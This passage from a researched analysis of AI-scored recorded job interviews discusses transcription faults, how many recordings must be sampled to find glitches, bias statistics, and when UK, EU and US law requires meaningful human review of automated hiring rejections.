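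The variation also limits how far the results of Avery and colleagues apply to other products. Their AI scores stayed level throughout the day while the human scores drifted, but Talenteria's trial version was evidently less steady than the tool they tested. An employer can't assume that its own software is more consistent than a tired recruiter just because another company's is.

Some faults become obvious only when a person compares the recording with the transcript. HireVue reports an average of under 10% wrong words for US English, but the rate could be much higher for some speakers. In a hypothetical example, the software gets 6% of words wrong for nine applicants in ten, and 40% wrong for the tenth, who has an unfamiliar accent or a speech impairment. The average is 9.4% (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 40%), but the tenth applicant's transcript may be useless. A US complaint against Intuit and HireVue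 alleges that the technology put a deaf applicant at a disadvantage.

Even in the study that favoured AI, the tool produced no score for 25 completed interviews because the answers were too short. A recruiter could have found out whether those applicants had little to say or had trouble with the microphone.

### How much watching does it take to find a fault?

An employer doesn't have to watch every recording to discover a common malfunction. According to eWeek, technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. If faults occur at that rate, a random sample of 42 recordings has a 95% chance of including at least one:

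1 − 0.93^42 ≈ 0.95

At ten minutes each, those recordings take seven hours to watch. If a fault affects only 1% of interviews, the employer needs to watch a sample of about 300 recordings, which takes 50 hours, to have the same chance of seeing it.

The sample must include low scorers, since a malfunction is likely to lower a score. An employer that watches only its top tier will mostly see interviews in which the software worked and will miss the recordings most likely to contain a fault.

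A random sample helps the employer fix the software, but it doesn't help an affected applicant whose recording isn't in the sample. If 700 of 10,000 interviews go wrong and staff watch 42 recordings, they will find about three of the 700. They would then need to search for the others, perhaps by looking for long silences or repeated questions in the transcripts.

Much of the case against human review also doesn't apply when reviewers only check for faults. A reviewer can check that the interviewer asked each question properly, that the sound is clear and that the transcript is accurate. If something went wrong, the applicant can repeat the interview. The reviewer need not rescore the applicant, so the anchoring and uneven scoring that Avery and colleagues found would matter much less.

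### Would more human review be fairer to women and minorities?

Avery and colleagues found that their recruiters shortlisted fewer women and fewer applicants from underrepresented minorities than the AI did, though many people hope human reviewers would correct software that discriminates. The minority applicants were mostly Black or Hispanic.

| Group | Share of all interviewed applicants | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% | AI's top 10% |
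|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The AI's shortlists were not as clearly fairer as the paper's emphasis on diversity suggests. Compared with the applicant pool, the recruiters' shortlist slightly underrepresented women and minority applicants, while the AI's shortlists overrepresented them by a larger margin.

US regulators use a rule of thumb for such differences, the four-fifths rule. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

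impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. In the recruiters' top 25%, the ratio for women is about 0.84. In the AI's top 25%, the ratio for men is about 0.65. These figures are rough because they combine three jobs that attracted very different proportions of men and women, and regulators look at each job separately.

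The AI's preference could still be correct if the women gave better interviews. Its scores predicted later careers better, and Avery and colleagues found no difference by sex or ethnicity in how well the scores predicted them. But LinkedIn outcomes also depend on how fairly other employers treat women and minorities, so they can't show which shortlist was fair. The study does give good reason to doubt that watching more recordings would by itself make recruiters' shortlists more diverse.

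Watching recordings may make hiring less fair, because they reveal an applicant's face and accent, which this AI never used. People who took AI interviews in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment reported gender discrimination half as often as those with human interviewers, according to Chicago Booth. When the software is biased, reviewers may follow it, as people did in the experiments with biased recommendations.

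### Discrimination that no single recording shows

Bommasani and colleagues found a different kind of unfairness in data from pymetrics, which scored applicants on online games. Across all applications, its software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

The results were different when the researchers examined each position separately. About 11% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Positions with an adverse impact on Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

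An average across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose software recommends 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and 50% of White and 60% of Black applicants for another. If each job attracts the same number of people from each group, the overall rates are 55% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants. The combined ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.91, even though the first job's ratio is only 0.67.

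Watching recordings is a poor way to discover this kind of disparity. A reviewer might see 50 interviews from the first job and find every rejection reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone counts recommendations by group and by job, which doesn't require watching any interviews. Once an employer knows about a disparity, recordings can help explain it. Staff might find that the transcripts were worse for one group, or that a question assumed experience that few people in that group had. The pymetrics case had no interviews to play, so this possibility remains untested.

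### When one tool rejects a person everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied for several positions. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got a "do not recommend" from all ten, which is more than the researchers would expect by chance. An applicant would have to submit 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

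Shared software is a plausible cause. Forty-two of the pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company. Pymetrics also stored an applicant's game results and reused them for other applications within 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. Recorded interviews usually give an applicant a new attempt with each employer, but a scoring model that several employers share may still give the same way of speaking a lower score each time.

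Inconsistency makes human recruiters less accurate, but it could also make an applicant less likely to be rejected everywhere. If one recruiter underrates an applicant because it is still morning, another may see the same person in the evening. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

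This supports having different people review low scorers at different employers, but only if they reach their own conclusions. If they all defer to the same score, the applicant will get the same result each time. Repeated rejection doesn't always show a mistake, since some people apply for jobs that don't suit them. In a simulation, every applicant earned a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so everyone was suitable for something by the software's own standards.

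### What does an applicant get from a review?

Some candidates want a human review even if it wouldn't change the decision. They want to know that someone considered their answers, and to hear a reason for the decision that the reviewer can defend. Studies of predictive accuracy can't measure the value of such a review to them.

Software can also write a reason for rejecting an applicant, but the reason may be unreliable. Privacy International found that both platforms produced written summaries of each application, and that the wording differed between identical candidates. Neither platform explained how it turned the content of a CV into a number. A recruiter who copies such a summary into a rejection email passes on one of several explanations the software might have given. If she has watched the interview, she can tell the applicant, for example, that the third answer described the team's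 work but not the applicant's own part in it.

Employers don't need to watch every recording to give rejected candidates a reason. If an employer rejects 900 people and 5% ask for a reason, a recruiter has 45 recordings to watch, which takes seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. But a recruiter who first watches a recording after the rejection can explain the decision only in hindsight. Someone else may have the job by then, so a review on request can't replace one before the decision if the aim is to correct mistakes.

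The imbalance of effort strengthens the applicant's claim. In the second micro1 experiment, about 6,400 people spent roughly 40 minutes each on the AI interview, or about 4,170 hours in total. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process reduced recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82. Applicants therefore spent around 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved.

However, promising a human review may do little to persuade applicants to complete a recorded interview. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would assess their recorded interview and others that the hiring team would. The completion rate was only 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The recorded format put off far more people. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% for a live video call with a person. Among applicants who had no interview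 to do, 85% confirmed that they were still interested.

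## When do UK and EU law require human review?

Neither UK nor EU law requires a person to review every recorded interview. Both have special rules for solely automated decisions, which do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in each decision. If nobody does, a UK employer may generally let software reject applicants as long as the employer gives them certain rights, including human review on request. An EU employer may do so only under one of three exceptions.

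### Why the quality of review matters in law

The special rules apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no person meaningfully takes part in making it. A job rejection can have such an effect, and National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a legal commentary on the EU rules, lists it as an example alongside loss of income and denial of credit. Disputes about hiring software are therefore mostly about whether a person meaningfully took part in the decision.

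Two applicants can get the same low score and the same rejection email but have different legal rights if a recruiter considered only one applicant's answers.

An employer can easily break these rules without realising it. If it believes its recruiters make the decisions, it has no reason to set up the safeguards that automated decisions require. The ICO found many UK employers in this position.

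### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, is its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, sums up the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

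Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. The ICO classes suitability scores as profiling. The more an employer relies on these scores, the harder it will be to show that a person was meaningfully involved.

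Human review passes the ICO's test only if the reviewer has the power to change the decision and considers whether the software's result is right. The manager in the red, amber and green case study had that power but only glanced at the red candidates, so those candidates' rejections fail the test.

Employers then have a choice. They can make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, which takes the process outside the special rules. Or they can accept that software makes some of the decisions and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These must let the applicant:

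- receive information about the decision;
- make representations about it;
- obtain human intervention;
- contest the decision.

The ICO leaves this choice to the employer. An employer that lets software decide without providing the safeguards risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

While the Act was still a bill, critics objected in a submission published by the UK Parliament that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where special category data is involved. They also warned that the bill could miss a chance to improve the safeguards and that it let ministers redefine central concepts. Article 22D does let ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser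 than the ICO's.

### A manager who watches only the high scorers

Suppose 1,000 people record interviews for a UK employer, and a manager treats them in four ways. The numbers are invented, and the last column applies the ICO's reasoning to them.

| What the manager does | Applicants | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the recording, considers the score and CV, then decides | 100 | Meaningful human involvement |
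| Reads the transcript, considers whether the score fits it, then decides | 50 | Meaningful human involvement |
| Looks only at the score, then rejects | 150 | Solely automated |
| Never opens the file, because the vacancy is already filled | 700 | Probably solely automated |

The employer owes the Article 22C safeguards to at least 150 applicants and probably to 850. The manager's careful work on the other 150 doesn't change that. The ICO says human involvement must apply to "every candidate, not just those who score highly".

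In the ICO's example of a process that passes, a recruiter reviews all the scores and profiles, including the candidates' responses to interview questions, weighs up the tool's recommendations, and can also consult other material such as CVs. The example doesn't mention playing a recording, so reading a transcript may be enough. Reading only the scores is not enough, and the ICO tells employers whose managers rely only on fit scores to change the process or apply the safeguards.

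The 700 unopened files are harder to classify. If the manager opened files in random order, the employer could fairly say that it made no decision about these applicants and stopped looking once it had enough good people. But if she worked down a ranking, the software determined who would be left over. The ICO's findings support this, because it counts managers "not intervening at all" among the ways scores influenced decisions about low scorers. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, makes a similar argument about EU law, that a tool that hides low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view can determine the outcome without issuing a rejection.

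The ICO looks for human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage, so involvement elsewhere in the process doesn't help these applicants either. Psychologists and managers may have helped to design the scoring model, but the ICO doesn't count their work, because they did it long before anyone applied and could not influence a particular result. A live interview in the final round also can't make up for an automated rejection in the first.

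The ICO sets no minimum time for a review. The test concerns what the reviewer considers, which is harder for an outsider to check than the time they spend. A recruiter might need only a minute to read an answer and see that the applicant lacks essential experience, or could play a whole recording without paying attention.

### When an answer reveals health or religion

Article 22B has a stricter rule for *special category data*, which includes information about a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership. Software alone may not take a significant decision based even partly on such data unless one of two conditions applies:

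- the applicant has explicitly consented to all the data processing on which the decision is based;
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

Recorded interviews can pick up this kind of information by accident. If the software asks an applicant about overcoming a difficulty and she describes going back to work after cancer treatment, the transcript that the model scores will contain health data. The employer might argue that the model rated her resilience and not her health, but it could struggle to show that the medical details had no effect on the rating. Whether such a decision is "based partly" on health data seems to be an open question.

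Asking every applicant for consent may not solve the problem. The ICO found that many employers relied on consent or contract as their general legal basis for handling applicants' data, and it considers both unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. It was not discussing explicit consent under Article 22B, but a person who needs a job is no freer to refuse explicit consent. Human review is therefore safer for answers that contain special category data, and an employer can't know in advance which answers will.

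### UK guidance and enforcement

The ICO may still change its detailed reading of the new articles. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft that was open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May 2026. In August, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the final version was due that summer. It had probably not appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to "forthcoming AI and ADM [automated decision-making] guidance products".

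Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. According to Mondaq, the code should take effect in 2027 at the earliest. On 9 November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

The ICO doesn't appear to have announced a fine or enforcement order against any employer over automated hiring since the new articles took effect. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations. The article may not be fully reliable, because it also claims that most employers "audited" are already non-compliant, whereas the ICO said its study was not an audit.

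Individual complaints may not lead to enforcement either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action. The dispute is about data protection complaints in general, but a rejected applicant who complains would depend on the same system.

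### The EU starts from a ban

The EU still has the rule that the UK gave up. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with them, EU or national law authorises it, or they explicitly consent.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| May software alone reject an applicant? | Yes, with safeguards | Only under one of the three exceptions, with safeguards |
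| What if the decision uses special category data? | Explicit consent, or a contract or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest |
| Can the applicant ask for a human review? | Yes | Yes, where an exception allows the automated decision |

Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that some EU countries have authorised automated decisions in certain circumstances, but fully automated hiring decisions remain much more restricted in the EU than in the UK.

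The contract exception could matter most to large employers. Guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018 give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. They accept that automated decisions may be necessary if the employer cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications.

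However, necessity is a strict standard, and saving time doesn't automatically meet it. An employer with 50,000 ten-minute recordings would need more than 8,300 hours to watch them. One with 300 would need only 50 hours, so it would find it much harder to claim that it had no practical alternative. The example also involves removing irrelevant applications, so it gives less support to an employer whose software ranks qualified people and rejects those below a cut-off.

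### When does a score become a decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it just supplied scores, while the lenders made the decisions.

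The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. The lender generally would not have that information.

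A bottom-tier interview score can have much the same effect. If an employer rejects nearly everyone in that tier, it arguably draws strongly on the score, even though a recruiter submits each rejection. Unlike SCHUFA, which calculated scores for its own business, an interview vendor usually handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, so the employer would normally be responsible for the automated decision. The vendor might share that responsibility if it used the data for its own purposes. The judgment concerned credit, so the courts would still have to decide how it applies to hiring.

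The court also described the EU's Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if the affected person never objects. UK courts may take the judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

### Human intervention that is only symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with weak human involvement. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and said its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The drivers had no chance to give their side. The court found that the human intervention was not much more than a symbolic act and treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

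A manager who approves rejections in bulk has a similar problem, since Uber's process also involved a member of staff. But dismissing a driver for fraud is more serious than turning down an applicant, so a court might accept a lighter review in hiring.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, says in its announcement *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence" of human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low customer ratings. According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), the Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions, which the company made between 2018 and 2022.

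Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, so a large employer could face a heavy penalty even if its software rejected relatively few people.

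The court ruling is more relevant than the fine to employers whose managers approve software's results. The regulator found that nobody at Uber had intervened, so it did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has set a demanding standard for recruitment. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a formal warning to a company that planned to use AI to score and rank CVs. The company had said that a person would always make the final decision. The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion, not one predetermined by the software's output. A warning is preventive, so the AEPD did not have to establish that the company had broken the law.

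An employer could fail that standard even if its recruiters play every recording, because a recruiter who hears a good answer and still defers to the score has not reached an independent conclusion.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. The action will cover candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and applicants' right of access to their data. National regulators can choose whether to join, so scrutiny may vary by country.

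### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR. As of November 2026, the EU was still negotiating changes to the GDPR and had not amended the article. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would weaken the argument that an employer with 300 recordings must watch them because it has time to.

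The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) list many of the Council's changes to the GDPR but don't mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the Council kept the Commission's wording. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

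### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Unlike Article 22, this classification doesn't depend on whether the software decides alone. National Law Review notes that a recruitment system may be high-risk even where a person formally makes the final decision. So an employer can't avoid the Act just by adding a human reviewer.

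Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

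Neither article requires a person to examine every applicant's answers. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but the Act contains no such rule for hiring. An employer might comply with the Act by having trained staff monitor the system, investigate suspicious results and overrule it where necessary, even if nobody opens most low scorers' recordings. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the rejection of those applicants.

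Employers also have more time to prepare than they originally expected. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Is a review on request any use to someone who doesn't know?

One objection to review on request is that people won't ask for one unless they know that software rejected them. The ICO's findings on current practice largely support this objection. Candidates generally knew that employers used automated tools, because they had to interact with the tools. But most of the privacy information that the ICO examined was too vague to explain how employers used the data or whether they made automated decisions. Some employers described the tools only in general terms, and some just referred candidates to another company's privacy policy.

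Someone who talks to interview software knows that it exists, but she doesn't know whether anyone at the company considered her answers afterwards. If she assumes that a recruiter watched the interview and preferred someone else, she has no reason to ask for a human review.

An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions doesn't tell applicants about automated rejection. Applicants therefore don't challenge it, and nobody tests whether the employer was right. Many employers in the ICO's study had general procedures for contesting hiring decisions and bringing in a person, but applicants lacked the information that would have given them a reason to use those procedures.

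A simple calculation shows how much this information matters:

reviews = rejected applicants × share who know × share of those who ask

Suppose software rejects 900 people, 10% of them know that software rejected them, and 20% of those who know ask for a review. At ten minutes per recording, the employer would need three hours to review 18 recordings. If everyone knew, it would need 30 hours to review 180. Suppose also that 45 of the 900 deserved to advance and were as likely as the others to ask. A perfect reviewer would find about one of them among the 18 recordings and nine among the 180. Reviewing all 900 would take 150 hours, and the reviewer could find all 45.

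Employers therefore save work when applicants know less, but UK law doesn't allow them to keep applicants uninformed. Article 22C requires employers to give applicants information about the decision as well as a right to human intervention. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that, under the ICO's draft guidance, applicants must be told the actual outcome and which aspects of their case influenced it. Repeating the privacy notice isn't enough. An employer would probably meet this standard by telling an applicant that software rejected her because her answer about handling complaints scored below the cut-off, and that she can ask a person to look at it. The objection is therefore stronger against employers' current practice than against the law.

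Article 22C sets no deadline for human review, so even with better notices, a review could come after the employer has filled the job. Ministers could add a deadline through regulations.

EU law depends less on what the applicant knows. An automated rejection that fits none of the exceptions is unlawful whether or not anyone asks for a review. From December 2027, employers will also have to tell applicants about high-risk hiring software that only assists a human decision, even if they believe their managers make the decisions.

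Until then, EU applicants can use their right of access to ask what data an employer holds about them and how the employer used it. Requests like these helped start the Uber case, in which the Swiss group PersonalData.io assisted French drivers who wanted to know how algorithms had affected their work. The Council's proposal would let companies treat some requests as excessive if they can prove "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A request from an applicant who only wants to know whether anyone watched her interview should not count as abusive.

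## When do US laws require human review, and who is liable without it?

No US law in force in December 2026 appears to require a person to examine an applicant's recorded answers before an employer rejects them. Colorado comes closest, and from 1 January 2027 its law will give rejected applicants a right to ask for human review. Other rules require employers to give notices, commission audits or report data, but some of these duties do not apply if a person takes part in the decision. Discrimination law applies whether or not a person takes part, so an employer can be liable for the effects of a score even if a recruiter watched every recording.

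| Rule | What triggers it | Can a human reviewer take the employer outside it? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law: notice, consent, deletion | AI analyses a recorded video interview | No | Yes |
| Illinois video interview law: reporting | The employer "relies solely" on AI analysis to choose whom to interview in person | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | The employer uses AI in hiring | No | Yes |
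| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer uses a score to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Often | Yes |
| California civil rights rules | Software makes a hiring decision or helps a person make it | No | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Yes, if the reviewer meets three conditions | From 1 January 2027 |
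| Colorado's law on automated decisions | The software's output "materially influences" the decision | Generally no | From 1 January 2027 |
| Federal discrimination law | Intentional discrimination or an unjustified discriminatory effect | No | Yes |

### Illinois and the word "solely"

The *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* in the Illinois Compiled Statutes (2023) applies when an employer asks applicants for Illinois jobs to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses", and get their consent. The employer must also delete the video within 30 days of an applicant's request and tell anyone with a copy to do the same.

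The consent rule gives applicants an indirect route to human review. An employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse, so if it still wants to consider them, a person must review their answers. But the Act doesn't require the employer to offer another way to apply, and refusals may be rare. HireVue's Dina Taylor told USA Today, in an article republished by Money Talks News, that 4% of candidates at one client opted out of an AI-conducted interview.

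Using the right to deletion can hurt an applicant who suspects a mistake, because nobody can check the score against the answers once the recording and transcript are gone.

Since 2022 the Act has also required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they do and don't interview in person, and of those they hire. This applies only if an employer "relies solely upon an artificial intelligence analysis of a video interview" to decide who gets an in-person interview. The state's commerce department must analyse the data for signs of racial bias.

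The director of the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity reported that no employer had submitted data for the year to November 2022 (Richards (2023)) or the year to November 2023 (Richards (2024)). The department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) also records no submissions for the following year.

Illinois employers probably filed no reports for three years because some didn't know about the duty and others concluded that a recruiter's click exempted them. It is hard to believe that none of them let AI alone choose whom to interview in person, since HireVue says its customers often use automated actions to advance or reject candidates. The Act doesn't define what it means to rely "solely" on AI, and its text sets no penalty for failing to report.

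An employer could reach that conclusion in a situation like the ICO's case study, where a manager only glanced at red candidates before rejecting them. The employer could argue that it doesn't rely solely on AI, because a person approves every result and sometimes reads the answers. The ICO wouldn't accept that argument, but Illinois has no equivalent guidance on when a person's involvement counts.

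The Act's wording leaves other gaps. An employer whose next round is a live video call could argue that it isn't choosing anyone for an "in-person interview". The Act refers to video, so it may not cover an AI interviewer that talks to applicants by phone. Even a complete report would include figures on race and ethnicity but not the number of recordings that a person opened.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has covered AI in hiring more broadly. It bans discriminatory decisions made with AI and requires employers to disclose that they use it, according to Mondaq. Unlike the reporting duty, it applies whether or not a person also took part. Employers should tell applicants about the software but need not tell them whether anyone will watch their interview. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, expected the state's human rights department to write rules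 on what the notice must contain and how employers must give it.

### New York City's test of how much a score counts

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies when an employer uses a tool's output to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, to cover only employers that rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds.

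Suppose an employer's policy weights the interview score at 40%, the résumé at 30% and the recruiter's opinion at 30%. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the other two. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer applies to the policy as written.

The recruiter may still reject bottom-tier applicants after glancing at the score. In practice the score then outweighs everything else, so the employer should still comply with the law. But the employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and an outsider who sees only the policy can't tell that the recruiter ignores the policy.

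Employers covered by the law must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. If a tool scores candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 275 | 55% |
| Women | 500 | 225 | 45% |

The impact ratio for women is 0.82 (45 ÷ 55), and it would be the same whether recruiters watched all 1,000 recordings or none. Reviewers could change the findings of a selection-rate audit by reversing some of the results, but the audit still wouldn't show how many answers they had examined.

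Many of the published audits also have basic faults. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Some audits reported the demographics of the candidates who advanced but didn't test whether the tool filtered out qualified people from some groups more than others. The law puts every duty on the employer, so a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

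Sharma and Molamohammadi cite researchers who found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports and called this result "null compliance". A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because its recruiters have enough discretion.

New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation for each day it continues (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

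### California's two sets of rules

California regulates hiring software under both civil rights law and privacy law, and a human reviewer matters only under the second.

California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules, in force since October 2025, covering software that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one. This includes software that produces a score for a recruiter to read before deciding. The rules confirm that employers may not use such software to discriminate, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. Those records could show an applicant's score and the outcome, but the rules don't specifically require a log of who opened the interview.

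The privacy agency's rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. An employer falls outside them if a person is involved in the decision and meets three conditions. The person must:

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision;
- analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

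A recruiter who sees only "bottom tier" and clicks "reject" fails the second condition. A recruiter who also reads the résumé but never opens the interview recording arguably fails it too, because the applicant's answers are relevant. This reading is untested, since the rules don't mention recordings or set a minimum time for review. Like the UK's definition of meaningful human involvement, the three conditions make it harder for an employer to rely on a reviewer in name only.

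If the reviewer doesn't meet the conditions, the employer must notify applicants before it uses the tool and explain its use to those who ask. It must also let applicants opt out, unless it qualifies for an exception. One exception covers hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, provided they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant could therefore learn that software made the decision and still have no right to have a human make it.

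Employers must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers, so many automated systems may fall outside them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Colorado's law applies even when a manager decides

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new statute, Senate Bill 26-189, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the old law's annual impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026).

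Colorado's AI law defines the technology it regulates to include scores and rankings that an employer uses to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about a person, according to the law firm Proskauer. The law's duties apply if the output "materially influences" a decision on a matter such as employment. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the output need only be more than a trivial factor, and that the law has no general exception for human review.

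Colorado has since adopted detailed rules. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, or if the employer uses it to narrow down the information that person considers. The law could therefore cover a tool that ranks candidates if a manager interviews mainly the highest-ranked ones, even though she makes the final choice.

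An October draft of the rules went further, presuming that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* gives an example from the draft in which the presumption applied even though the manager had interviewed every candidate and read their files. The employer could try to rebut the presumption, but to claim that its recruiters decided independently, it would need evidence of how they had reached their decisions.

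The law doesn't cover tools that employers use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for a person to review, so recordings could still go unwatched. An employer could have software summarise each interview without scoring it, and a recruiter could reject applicants after reading only the summaries. The law might not apply to that process, even though nobody had watched the applicants' answers. It probably would apply if the software also scored the interviews.

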